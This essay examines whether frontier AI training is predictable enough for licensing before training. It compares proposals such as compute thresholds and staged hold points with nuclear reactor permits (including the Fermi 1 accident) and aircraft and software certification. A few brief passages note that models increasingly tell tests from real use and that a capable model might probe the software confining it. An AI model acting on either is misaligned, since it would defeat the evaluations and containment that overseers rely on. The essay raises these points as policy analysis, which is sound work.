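# Is frontier AI training predictable enough to license like a reactor or an aircraft?

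## What a licence before training would have to know

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. The best-known families are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. Licensing before training, also called ex ante licensing, requires a company to get government permission before it starts a large training run for such a model. Some older industries already have similar rules. In the United States, a company needs a construction permit before it builds a nuclear reactor, and an airliner needs an approved design before it carries passengers. Regulators in those industries rely on engineering forecasts of how the finished reactor or aircraft will behave. Whether anyone can make a comparable forecast for an AI model depends on how companies build these models and what they can measure during development.

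### How developers make a frontier model

A model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are random before training. Pretraining adjusts them by repeating one process. Software feeds the model a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and an algorithm changes the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Repeating this across a large share of the useful text on the internet produces a base model with broad knowledge but little polish. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. During the run, developers save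 copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which are unfinished models that they can already test.

After pretraining comes post-training, in which developers train the base model further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can confirm as correct, as in mathematics and coding. They alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in ability since the start of 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from giving models more computing power when they answer, and less from size alone. An official who gives permission before pretraining therefore decides before the developer has made many of the choices that will shape what the model can do.

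The developer then connects the model to other software, such as a search engine, a filter for harmful requests, or the "scaffolding" that lets it plan and act over many steps. The developer's own staff often use the resulting system first, and outsiders know little about systems used internally. The developer may then release the model to the public, either through a website or programming interface it controls or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall the weights once they are published. The developer continues to make updates after release.

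### What developers can count and what they have to test

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ a week. At that rate, 50,000 chips would take about ten and a half weeks to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in several licensing proposals. Developers can calculate this before a run begins, and they have a strong financial reason to do so.

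Pretraining loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. For a text of N tokens it is L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model always gave the right token a probability of one quarter, the loss would be ln 4, or about 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it also falls as predictions improve. In this example it would be 4, the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens.

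A capability is something a model can do, such as finding flaws in software or guiding a novice through laboratory work. Developers have to measure it with a capability test, in which they give the model tasks and score its answers, rather than by inspecting the weights. In one competition described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

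Tests can mislead in both directions. Benchmark scores often overstate how useful a system is in practice. For dangerous abilities, the greater worry is that a test will miss something, because testers can only try the tasks and prompts that someone has thought of. For example, users found that language models answered hard problems better when asked to reason step by step, an ability the models already had. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Success on a hacking test is therefore decent evidence that a model is dangerous, but failure is weaker evidence that it is safe. These problems arise when testing a finished model on the developer's own machines.

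### Why the timing is hard

Before training there is no model to test, so an official could examine only the planned compute, the model's design, the data, the security of the data centre, the company's record, and perhaps results from smaller, similar models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was written by 24 researchers from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It conceded, in an appendix on legal definitions, that no rigorous method existed for telling in advance whether a planned model would have dangerous capabilities. This matters because a rule that covers development has to specify which projects it covers before the models exist.

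Their fallback was training compute, which is still the usual choice. Heim and Koessler defend it as a first filter because a developer can estimate it before training and outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it. Capability tests have neither advantage at that stage. But they also call compute a crude proxy for capabilities and an even cruder one for risk, and they would not use it to decide which precautions a developer must take. They noted that post-training improvements can help a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, while fine-tuning typically used only about 1% as much compute as pretraining. A developer can also stay under a compute threshold on purpose. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four known ways to get frontier abilities from a run below the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and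 using more compute when the model is run.

So permission before training has to rest on a forecast of capability, or else on something other than capability. The most detailed design for such a permission asks for both. Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, modelled it on American aircraft certification. A company planning a run above 10²⁶ FLOP would apply for a "Training Authorization", and its application would contain:

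- the model's full design, training data and intended use;
- a timetable for training, with the compute for each part;
- estimates of the model's performance at successive checkpoints, each with a tolerance range;
- safety measures, with a margin for abilities somewhat beyond those expected;
- the security of the sites that will train and store the model.

Four of these are statements about what the company will do, which an inspector can check in the usual way. But Salvador expected the checkpoint estimates to get the closest scrutiny, and would have the regulator reject most applications whose estimates it could not verify as reasonable. The required level of security also depends on these estimates, because a model likely to be more dangerous needs a better-guarded data centre.

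A medicine can be tested before it is licensed because the substance already exists. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a licence that depends, wholly or partly, on a required minimum of experiments with the product. Before an AI model is trained, there is no product, so the experiments would have to use a stand-in, such as a smaller model. Testing checkpoints can provide the first direct evidence partway through the training run, but not when the company applies to begin it.

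### Three meanings of "predictable"

People on both sides of the licensing argument often mean different things when they call AI training predictable or unpredictable.

People who call frontier training predictable may mean that developers can forecast pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that this loss falls so regularly as developers add compute, data and model size that a company can use fitted formulas, called scaling laws, to calculate what a given loss will cost. This regularity lowers investors' risk in paying for a larger model.

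A second meaning is that developers can forecast a particular hazard, such as whether a model trained to a given plan will be able to break into a bank's computers. Ganguli and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, argued that being able to predict a model's loss does not allow developers to do this. In their plainest example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, while a version with 13 billion managed 8% and the full model, with 175 billion, 80%. An ability that is near zero in smaller models and appears abruptly in larger ones is called an emergent capability. Such jumps are consistent with a smooth curve for loss, because any one task is a tiny part of what the loss averages over and can change quickly while the average changes slowly.

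The remaining meaning of "predictable" is that the worst outcome can be bounded even if the failure itself cannot be forecast. An engineer who cannot say whether a certain pipe will burst may still be able to show that, if it does, the water will stay in the basement. For an AI model, the equivalent would be an argument that, whatever the model turns out to be able to do, nobody can copy it, it cannot reach outside systems, and only a few named people can use it until the tests are finished. That argument depends on confidence in the confinement, not on knowing the model's abilities at the outset, and it no longer holds once the company opens the model to the public. It also weakens as models improve, because a model that is good at finding flaws in software may find them in the software that confines it.

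These claims are independent. A company could forecast its model's loss to the second decimal place without knowing whether the model will help a novice make a pathogen. It could be quite sure that the model will be good at hacking but have no way to limit the damage. Or it could know little about the model's abilities but keep it secure enough that this doesn't matter yet. Evidence that loss is predictable therefore settles little about licensing until someone specifies which kind of prediction the licence requires.

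### Where the proposal came from

Anderljung and colleagues distinguished a licence to deploy a model from a licence to develop one. A deployment licence would let a developer release a model widely once the developer had shown that the model met safety standards, much as a drug company must test a medicine before selling it. A development licence would come earlier and cover making the model. They regarded the deployment licence as closer to what other industries do, and the development licence as a possible complement.

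They wanted the earlier licence mainly because someone could steal or leak a model before its release, and a rule about release would then come too late. They added that developers use models internally and try them out on small groups before launch, which blurs the line between development and deployment, and that a company might never release a model and simply profit from what it produces. Early oversight would also teach regulators about the technology. As precedents, they cited the special certificate that experimental aircraft need in the United States and the federal programme that controls who may hold certain dangerous pathogens.

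"Frontier AI Regulation", a 2023 paper, sketched modest conditions for a development licence: adequate security against theft, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new run. Only the risk assessment involves anticipating what the model might do. The paper separately recommended predicting a model's capabilities from experiments on small versions of it, a practice that it said still needed development. It also said that licensing could be excessive for the models of 2023 and was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches appeared inadequate.

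The idea spread quickly. In September 2023 two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, proposed a framework that included licences for advanced models. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) proposed licensing the computing cluster as well as training and release, so Microsoft might need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI one licence to train a model there and another to release it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) went further than most, describing a regime in which developers would have to make the safety case for a model's release before they began developing it. By November 2026 the proposal had reached Congress. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that the Ban Superintelligence Act, which Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders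 are promoting, would set up a federal permit process for work on "advanced" AI and leave a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to define the term.

Opponents hold that granting or refusing a licence before training would be arbitrary. They argue that developers can forecast a model's average error but not which dangerous abilities it will have, which leaves the official with no relevant basis for a decision. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained in July 2026 that the US government's vetting of finished models was "seemingly arbitrary", because no public standard defined what made a model safe or dangerous. That complaint concerned release, and an official deciding before training would not even have a model to examine. Carpenter and Ezell raise a related doubt about any simple form of approval regulation. They argue that the harms from frontier AI are too uncertain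 for anyone to assign probabilities to them.

Supporters of staged permission reply that a forecast only has to be good enough to get the run safely to its next test, so nobody has to forecast the finished model. A regulator could allow a run to begin under strict security and set hold points, at which work stops until the developer has tested the latest checkpoint and received permission to continue. Under Salvador's scheme, a developer whose model exceeded its estimates would have to revise them and, if necessary, tighten security. In an extreme case, the regulator could pause the run.

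## Nuclear reactors: what regulators knew when they gave permission to build

American law has never required nuclear regulators to know how a reactor will behave before construction starts, though people who compare AI training with nuclear power often assume regulators have this knowledge. In 1954, when the United States had no commercial power reactor, Congress created a two-step licensing system. Regulators have since permitted construction of reactors with unfinished designs, in one famous case despite the doubts of their own safety advisers.

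### Permission to build and permission to run

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both promoting and regulating the industry. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), engineers were still unsure how radiation would change the materials inside a reactor, how long steel would last under stress there, and how water would react with uranium. The AEC also wanted companies to try several designs, so it could not write one detailed standard for all of them.

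Regulators judged each application separately. They let construction begin if the applicant could give "reasonable assurance" that the plant would run at the chosen site without undue risk to the public. They knew that people could reasonably object to building first and settling some safety questions later, but they saw no other way to develop nuclear power quickly.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's licensing work in 1975, still uses this system. The main rule is section 50.35 in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, or 10 CFR 50.35. In the text that FindLaw reproduces, the Commission may permit construction on incomplete information if it makes four findings:

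1. The applicant has described the proposed design, including the main engineering criteria and the major features that protect the public.
2. The applicant will supply the missing technical information in a final safety analysis report, and that information can reasonably wait until then.
3. If any safety feature still needs research, the applicant has described it and will carry out a research programme reasonably designed to settle the open questions.
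4. There is reasonable assurance that the research will settle those questions by the latest planned completion date, and that the company can build and operate the plant at that site without undue risk.

A company can start building a reactor while its engineers are still finding out whether a safety feature works, provided it has told the regulator which features are in doubt and how it will resolve those doubts. The construction permit does not approve the safety of any feature unless the applicant asks for that approval. The company needs an operating licence to run the plant. To get one, it must submit the complete safety analysis, and the Commission must find that the final design gives reasonable assurance of public safety.

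Under Part 52 of the same regulations, a company can instead apply for a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation. It has to present a finished design at the start, often one that the NRC has already certified. Before the company loads fuel, the NRC still checks that the completed plant has passed the inspections and tests listed in the licence. This optional route is the nearest nuclear equivalent to the full advance judgement that critics of AI licensing have in mind.

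The newest rules require no more at the outset than the older ones, although regulators now have seventy years of experience. Part 53, an optional route open to every reactor technology, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Contents of applications for construction permits; technical information*, an applicant may leave parts of the design undeveloped if it gives a plan of analysis, research or testing that provides "reasonable confidence" of having the evidence ready when it applies to operate. The Code's *Issuance of construction permits* requires the Commission to make nearly the same four findings as 50.35.

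In March 2026, the NRC used the older rule to authorise a construction permit for TerraPower's reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, a fast reactor cooled by liquid sodium, with molten salt to store the heat. *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (2025) says that most of the main features had worked in earlier reactors but that no single plant had combined them. The NRC staff made no finding on the safety of any individual feature, because the company had not asked for one. The heat exchanger between the sodium and the salt was still being researched, so the staff proposed a permit condition requiring progress reports.

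In its *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application*, the NRC's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards described the heat exchanger as one of the least mature parts of the plant. The committee listed other matters that TerraPower would have to establish before the plant could operate, including the passive cooling, the protection against sodium fires and the uncertainties in the company's calculations. It supported the permit anyway. Construction began in April (Nuclear News, *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer*, 2026). In November the NRC permitted a four-reactor plant in Texas, its third advanced reactor permit of the year. The company building that plant will also need a separate licence before it loads fuel.

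### The breeder reactor permit of 1956

The legal basis for permitting construction with partial knowledge comes from a dispute over an earlier sodium-cooled reactor. In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a fast breeder reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. A breeder makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, in this case about 1.2 times as much. Engineers had far less experience with this type than with water-cooled reactors.

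The AEC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, reviewed the application. As Walker and Wellock recount, it reported privately that there was "insufficient information" to give assurance that the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. It also doubted that the company could answer its questions in time to meet the schedule. The AEC's staff were more optimistic, because the company had agreed to run tests to address those questions.

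On 2 August the commissioners voted three to one to issue the permit, adding the word "conditional". One of the majority, Harold Vance, admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety. But he thought that waiting might delay an important programme, and that the chances were very good that research would resolve the safety questions. This was still a forecast, but about the success of the research rather than the behaviour of the reactor.

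Three labour unions challenged the permit. The AEC confirmed it in 1959 after long hearings. An appeals court set that decision aside in 1960, ruling that the AEC needed the same definitive finding of safety before construction as before operation. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed and restored the permit in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961).

Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, reasoned that Congress had plainly intended a company to get a construction permit, build the reactor and then apply to operate it, but had not specified what safety finding the AEC must make at the outset. The AEC's own regulation required it to find reasonable assurance about a "general type" of reactor before granting a construction permit, by definition on incomplete information. An operating licence required a finding about the final design. The AEC had also warned the company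 that the degree of assurance it accepted for construction would not be enough for operation.

Brennan thought this difference was justified because reactor technology was changing quickly, and engineers might solve a problem during construction that had once looked unsolvable. The majority also considered it significant that the AEC had repeatedly described its procedure to the responsible committee of Congress, which had never suggested changing it. The AEC had used the procedure for all nine developmental power reactors it had provisionally permitted.

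The ruling required the AEC to consider how safely the reactor would eventually run, not just the hazards of construction, and to have substantial evidence for its preliminary finding. It could postpone only the definitive finding. Two other protections did not depend on an exact forecast. The reactor sat underground inside thick layers of concrete, graphite and steel, beneath a building with a two-inch steel shield. That building could contain an explosion equal to 1,000 pounds of TNT, more than any expert witness thought at all likely. Even with an operating licence, the company could reach full power only in steps, with a public hearing at each step and no further increase until the AEC was satisfied.

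### The momentum objection

Justice William O. Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, dissented. Douglas pointed out that the AEC itself had conceded that nobody had positively established that a reactor like this could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant radioactive material. He wrote that if officials left that question until the company had finished building and spent millions, the public would be at a disadvantage, because by then "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". That momentum would come partly from the wish to save the investment and partly from the agency's reluctance to be responsible for an expensive reactor that could not be used. Senator Hubert Humphrey had raised the same worry when Congress debated the law in 1954.

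The majority replied that the AEC had no legal authority to consider the company's investment when deciding whether to grant an operating licence. The company knew it was building at its own risk and might lose everything. Before it could operate the reactor, it would have to file a full hazards report, the advisory committee would have to report publicly, and the unions could contest the licence at a hearing and then in court. The majority would not assume that the AEC would exceed its powers.

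That is a good answer on what the AEC was allowed to do, but Douglas was predicting how officials would behave, and the history of this permit gives his prediction some support. In June 1956, while the AEC was still reviewing the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress of plans to attend the groundbreaking on 8 August. Walker and Wellock conclude that AEC officials found it easier to assume that someone would solve the safety problems than to assume that companies would build reactors. Officials were therefore already under pressure to let the project proceed before the company had built anything.

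But industry evidently thought the AEC might refuse to let a company run a reactor it had built. Industry witnesses complained to Congress in 1954 that a company could lose large sums this way, and they tried again to change the law in 1955. Congress left the risk with the companies. In 1957, after the AEC had refused to give Michigan's governor a copy of the advisory committee's report, Congress also required the committee to publish its reports on licence applications and the AEC to hold public hearings on every reactor.

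The AEC eventually licensed this reactor for high-power operation, but that alone doesn't show whether it did so because of the evidence or because of the investment. Giving regulation to a separate agency, as Congress later did, removes one source of pressure but not the pressure from money already spent. A rule the NRC proposed in July 2026 could increase the sums at stake. According to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, companies could start building the parts of a plant that do not affect safety once the NRC had accepted their application for review, without waiting for a permit. An AI developer that had already paid for a training run would put similar pressure on a later decision about release.

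### What happened to the reactor

The company's reactor, Fermi 1, first sustained a chain reaction in August 1963, and its operators kept the power very low for more than two years. They received a high-power licence in December 1965 and began to raise the power in stages.

*Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016) describes the warnings that followed. It was written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the nuclear industry. In June 1966 the sodium leaving one fuel assembly was 20 to 25% hotter than the sodium leaving others. During a 60-hour run at half power in August, the difference reached 40 to 47%. The staff suspected faulty thermometers, so they shut the reactor down and moved four of the hot assemblies to see whether the high readings would move with them.

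They restarted it on 4 October. By the following afternoon the reactor had reached about 15% of full power, and some readings were still too high. The operators also noticed that the control rods, which slow the reaction, were further out than they should have been at that power. The fuel had already begun to melt. At 3:09 p.m. radiation alarms sounded, and dampers closed automatically to seal the building's ventilation. The operators then shut the reactor down by hand.

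A piece of safety equipment caused the accident. Late in the design, someone worried that molten fuel from a meltdown might collect at the bottom of the vessel and restart the chain reaction. The designers added metal cones to spread the fuel out and covered them with thin zirconium sheets to protect them from the heat. Some of the zirconium came loose, and the flowing sodium coolant carried it up against the bottom of the core, where it blocked the flow. The NRC's site history, *Fermi*, attributes the blockage to one loose plate, while Lochbaum counts two. Both report that two fuel assemblies partly melted. There was no abnormal release of radioactivity to the environment. Engineers decided that the cones served no useful purpose and removed them. The reactor restarted three years and nine months after the accident, and the company chose to close it in 1972.

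The review had therefore failed to predict the accident. Lochbaum argues that the designers could have caught the problem by asking what would happen if a liner broke loose. Apparently nobody asked, so the question was not on the research list, and a research programme can settle only the doubts that someone has raised. The company could also have learned from a sodium-cooled reactor in California that had partly melted seven years earlier, after similar temperature warnings.

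The closed dampers and the containment building worked even though no one had foreseen that a zirconium sheet would come loose. But only two assemblies melted, so the accident did not test the building against anything like the explosion it could withstand. A larger melt might have turned out differently.

Raising Fermi 1's power in stages had mixed results. It gave the operators two clear warnings at moderate power, as gradual increases are meant to, but they explained the warnings away and continued. A hold point would have helped only if someone had treated the readings as a reason not to restart. We can't tell from one reactor how often a staged licence prevents an accident, or whether Fermi 1 would have fared worse if the AEC had allowed it to go straight to full power.

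### Putting numbers on rare accidents

Since the 1970s, engineers have used probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely such accidents are. An analyst starts with an event, such as a loss of outside electricity, and asks which safety systems would have to fail for it to damage the reactor core. Multiplying the event's frequency by the probability of those failures gives the frequency of that accident. Adding the frequencies of all such accidents gives the plant's core-damage frequency per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year).

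Take an invented plant that loses outside power once every 20 years. It has two emergency generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50, and a last cooling system that fails one time in 10. If all these failures are independent, the frequency of core damage by this path is

0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.000002 per reactor-year,

or once in 500,000 years. Now suppose that in one power loss out of 200, a flood knocks out both generators at once. The chance of losing both rises from 0.0004 to about 0.0054, and core damage becomes more than 13 times as likely, at about once in 37,000 years. The generators themselves are no less reliable than before. The analyst has only stopped assuming that they fail separately. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, an earthquake cut off the outside power and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the generators.

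The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ accidents per reactor-year, or one accident in 26,316 years, as a typical result for a whole plant. The precision is misleading because the result depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions. The Union objects that risk studies assume plants always comply with safety rules, although operators report more than a thousand violations a year. It also objects that they assume reactor vessels cannot fail, although brittle metal forced the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts to close, and that they often estimate the probability of an accident but not the harm. No calculation includes a path to an accident that nobody has thought of, such as a zirconium sheet coming loose under the core.

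Checking the predictions against experience is difficult because there have been few accidents. The first large assessment, the US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. A review panel later criticized the study for greatly understating its uncertainty. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in *Nuclear Technology* named after the study's report number, compared the prediction with the record of water-cooled power reactors in the United States and abroad, and added the US Navy's reactors. It concluded that the predicted chance of a core melt could not be an underestimate.

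That conclusion was premature. Investigators later looked inside the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had overheated in 1979, and found that about half of its core had melted. At the study's rate of 1 core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the world's first 15,000 reactor-years should have produced 0.75 core-melt accidents on average. There were three major ones at power stations: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the study's rate had applied everywhere, the chance of three or more would have been about 4%. This comparison is rough, since the study examined two American plants and Chernobyl was a very different Soviet design. Without Chernobyl there are only two accidents, too few to support a firm conclusion. The record suggests that the 1975 estimate was too optimistic for the world as a whole, but it doesn't establish the true rate for any particular plant.

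Regulators therefore also study near misses, which are more common than accidents. In its accident precursor programme, the NRC takes events that happened and estimates how likely each was to lead to core damage. It calls an event significant if that chance was at least 1 in 1,000. The NRC calls this a "partial check" on the accident paths in the risk assessments.

The NRC permitted construction at Kemmerer with only part of this calculation done. The company's preliminary assessment covered failures inside the plant but left earthquakes, fires, floods and high winds for the operating licence. The assessment was still useful because it showed that the greatest risk of a radioactive release came from handling fuel. For earthquakes, the NRC staff looked at what would happen if several systems failed together, and estimated the radiation dose if nothing reduced the release. The company strengthened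 its earthquake precautions as a result. The staff also acknowledged that engineers have less experience in estimating the reliability of passive parts. These parts, which include the zirconium that came loose at Fermi 1, do their job without moving or switching on.

### What a reactor has that an AI model may lack

A nuclear regulator can give permission to build without a complete forecast partly because scientists have already measured how uranium and sodium behave, and those properties don't change from one project to the next. In the Kemmerer design, rising temperatures slow the nuclear reaction until the reactor settles at a safe power. Sodium also boils well above the reactor's working temperature, so the coolant stays near atmospheric pressure, with little force to push radioactive material out. Engineers can calculate these effects before anyone builds the plant, though the Advisory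 Committee on Reactor Safeguards still wants the uncertainties worked out. AI developers have no comparable theory connecting a training plan to the finished model's abilities.

A reactor also has a defined design that specifies what each part is supposed to do, so the applicant can name the parts that are still unproven and the regulator can require a research programme for each. Such a list can miss something, as Fermi 1 showed. An AI developer can describe its model's architecture and training data just as exactly, but that description does not divide the model into parts with known functions, and the developer may not know which abilities to list as open questions.

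Finally, a reactor has a physical barrier, which engineers can design for the worst accident they consider credible even if they don't know what will cause it. Computer security can partly serve the same purpose for a model under development. But unlike molten fuel, a model could search for weaknesses in the barrier, and someone could make a working copy of the model by stealing a file.

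## Aircraft: how certification handles what cannot be tested in advance

A company in the United States can build a new airliner without a permit, although it would need a construction permit to build a reactor. It does need permission to fly the aircraft, to manufacture copies and to carry passengers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants these permissions separately, based on different evidence.

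### From prototype to passengers

A manufacturer first applies for a type certificate, which is approval of the design, and agrees with the FAA on the regulations the design has to meet. *Innovation, Engineering Practice, and Product Liability in Commercial Aviation*, a 1994 National Academies report, put the time between a company's decision to go ahead and certification at four to five years.

During those years the first aircraft fly on an experimental certificate. The company tells the FAA what it wants to find out and where it will fly. The FAA normally confines test flights to open water or sparsely populated land, and the aircraft may not carry paying passengers. Test pilots extend the range of speeds and altitudes in small steps, while engineers compare each flight with their predictions. At this stage the FAA needs evidence only that a trained crew can make these flights without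 endangering people on the ground, not that the design is fit for the public. This certificate is the closest thing aviation has to permission for a training run, and it depends more on limiting who is exposed to the risk than on knowing how the aircraft will perform.

To earn the type certificate, the company must show through calculations, laboratory tests and flights that the design meets each regulation. For example, engineers load the wings to one and a half times the greatest force they expect in service, and fire dead birds into a running engine. Towards the end, the aircraft must fly at least 150 hours, or 300 if it has a new type of turbine engine, to show that its equipment works reliably.

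When a design has features that the regulations did not anticipate, the FAA writes special conditions, which are extra requirements intended to make it as safe as the ordinary rules would. It did this in 2007 for the large lithium-ion batteries in the Boeing 787. Boeing estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, two batteries overheated within two weeks. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of two such failures by then would have been at most about 1 in 20,000. The FAA grounded the aircraft for three months. Investigators still had not established the cause when flights resumed, so Boeing's changes included a steel box to contain a fire and a pipe to carry the smoke outside.

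A type certificate covers only an aircraft's design. To manufacture copies routinely, the company gets a production certificate, which the FAA grants after inspecting how the factory controls its parts, suppliers and workmanship. Each finished aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is in a safe condition. If experience later reveals a danger, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive ordering changes to every aircraft of that type.

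### One catastrophe in a billion hours

Under FAA guidance, any failure that would probably destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which engineers take to mean no more than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived this number from accident statistics. Airliners had once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those came from failures in the aircraft's systems, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that a large aircraft had about 100 possible failures of this severity and divided that rate equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion hours.

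Regulators set looser limits for less severe failures. A "hazardous" failure may happen at most once in 10 million flight hours, and a "major" one at most once in 100,000. They also require that no single fault, however rare, can cause a catastrophic failure.

Flight testing cannot come close to confirming the billion-hour target. Suppose a fault occurs at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of flying T hours without seeing it is e^(−λT). A test without failures gives 95% confidence in the target only if a system that just missed it would have had no more than a 5% chance of passing. That requires

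T = −ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 billion hours,

or about 340,000 years. A hundred aircraft flying day and night would need 3,400 years. Meanwhile, a system that failed once every thousand hours, a million times too often, would have a 74% chance of getting through a 300-hour programme without a failure.

For hardware, engineers get around this as reactor analysts do, by assuming that parts fail independently and multiplying their failure probabilities. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) explained why this method does not work for software. Software doesn't wear out. Its faults are design mistakes that are present from the start and cause failures only when an input triggers them.

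Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, first considered testing software without examining its internal workings. If a program has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, even 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years on average to produce one failure. Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help much either. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the one-in-a-billion target, and finding the last one alone would take hundreds of thousands of years.

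The remaining hope was to have separate teams write the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. Suppose three versions receive one input a second and each fails on one input in a million. If their failures are independent, two of them will fail together about once in 90 million hours. But separate teams can make the same mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli calculated that without independence, the three-version system might fail as often as once in 100 hours. Ruling out such a high failure rate would take the same impossibly long test.

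Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion after also considering arguments from good engineering practice. Combining every kind of evidence supported stronger claims about dependability, but for some real systems these claims still fell short of the target by several orders of magnitude. Society could then refuse to use the system, use it with limited confidence, or openly accept a less demanding target, at least at first. Littlewood and Strigini regarded the last option as a political decision about acceptable risk.

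*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) concluded that this was still true. Cheap computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but confidence in those tests depended on whether the simulator was realistic and whether the program checking the results was correct. The paper also corrected readers who had taken the earlier argument to set a fixed limit on what anyone could demonstrate, explaining that the limit depends on the system and on what evidence engineers can collect about it.

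### Approving software by how people wrote it

Certifiers instead approve aircraft software mainly on how rigorously it was developed. The usual standard is DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B in 2011. Engineers first work out the worst effect a software failure could have, which determines the software's level, from A (a catastrophe) to E (no effect on safety). *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) lists 71 objectives for Level A, 69 for B, 62 for C and 26 for D. Developers write requirements for the software, trace the code back to them, and derive tests from them. At Level A, they must also show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For many objectives, someone other than the author has to check the work.

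None of this measures a failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* recounts that the standard omits guidance on predicting reliability from development data because existing methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini had paraphrased DO-178B more harshly, as requiring a very low failure probability and then accepting some other, insufficient method because nobody could prove that software met this requirement. Some people called their paraphrase a caricature.

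The record is nevertheless very good. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) noted that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and that nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner carrying passengers to software failure. Daniels found this surprising as well as comforting, because nobody had published data on why the standard worked. An analysis of software for a military transport aircraft had found no significant difference in defects between Levels A and B. If nobody knows which of the 71 objectives matter, a company trying to save money could drop an important one.

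The record also depends on what counts as a software failure. In 1993 an Airbus A320 ran off a wet runway in Warsaw and two people died. The software had followed its requirements by delaying the braking systems until its sensors showed the aircraft firmly on the ground. Daniels found that in most computer-related incidents, as in this one, the software correctly followed flawed requirements.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) recommends DO-178C's documentation and outside checks as a model for AI. An AI developer could keep equally thorough records of its decisions. But DO-178C gives confidence largely because engineers can trace code to a requirement, and nobody can do that with a frontier model's weights.

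### Downer's argument from long service

If tests can't establish such reliability and nobody knows why the software standard works, it is odd that airliners are so safe. John Downer, who studies technology and society at the University of Bristol, tries to explain this in *Rational Accidents* (2024), which develops an argument he set out in detail in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017).

Downer points out that tests never exactly match the real world, and engineers can't list every difference that might matter. In the bird tests, for example, they use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture, and they still argue about the number, species and speed. Such doubts matter a great deal for a machine that must run for a billion hours without failing, because something very obscure will probably happen in that time, but they hardly matter for one that may fail every thousand hours.

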